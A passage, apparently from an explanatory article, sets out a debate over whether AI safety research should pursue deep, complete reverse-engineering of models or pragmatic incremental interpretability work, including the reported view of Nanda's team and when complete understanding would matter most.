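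Other defenders of ambitious research argue that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that nobody could have justified Newton's work in advance by its applications. They fear that the next generation of safety researchers will give up on a deep theory of intelligence without having tried to find one. Their opponents reply that most progress is incremental, and that incremental work can reduce risk substantially without solving the whole problem.

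Nanda's team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to continue with it, though its members disagree about how much. But the team thinks too many researchers already prefer this kind of work. It also considers near-complete reverse-engineering unnecessary for making advanced AI go well.

Whether the team is right about that depends partly on which failures matter most. If a failure is common enough to appear in tests, researchers can look for its cause with simple methods, fix it, and measure how often it still occurs. Complete understanding would be most valuable for failures that are too rare to appear in tests or that occur only outside them. To rule out such a failure, researchers have to account for every part of the model that could produce it, including the long tail of heuristics that the pragmatic approach leaves unexplained.
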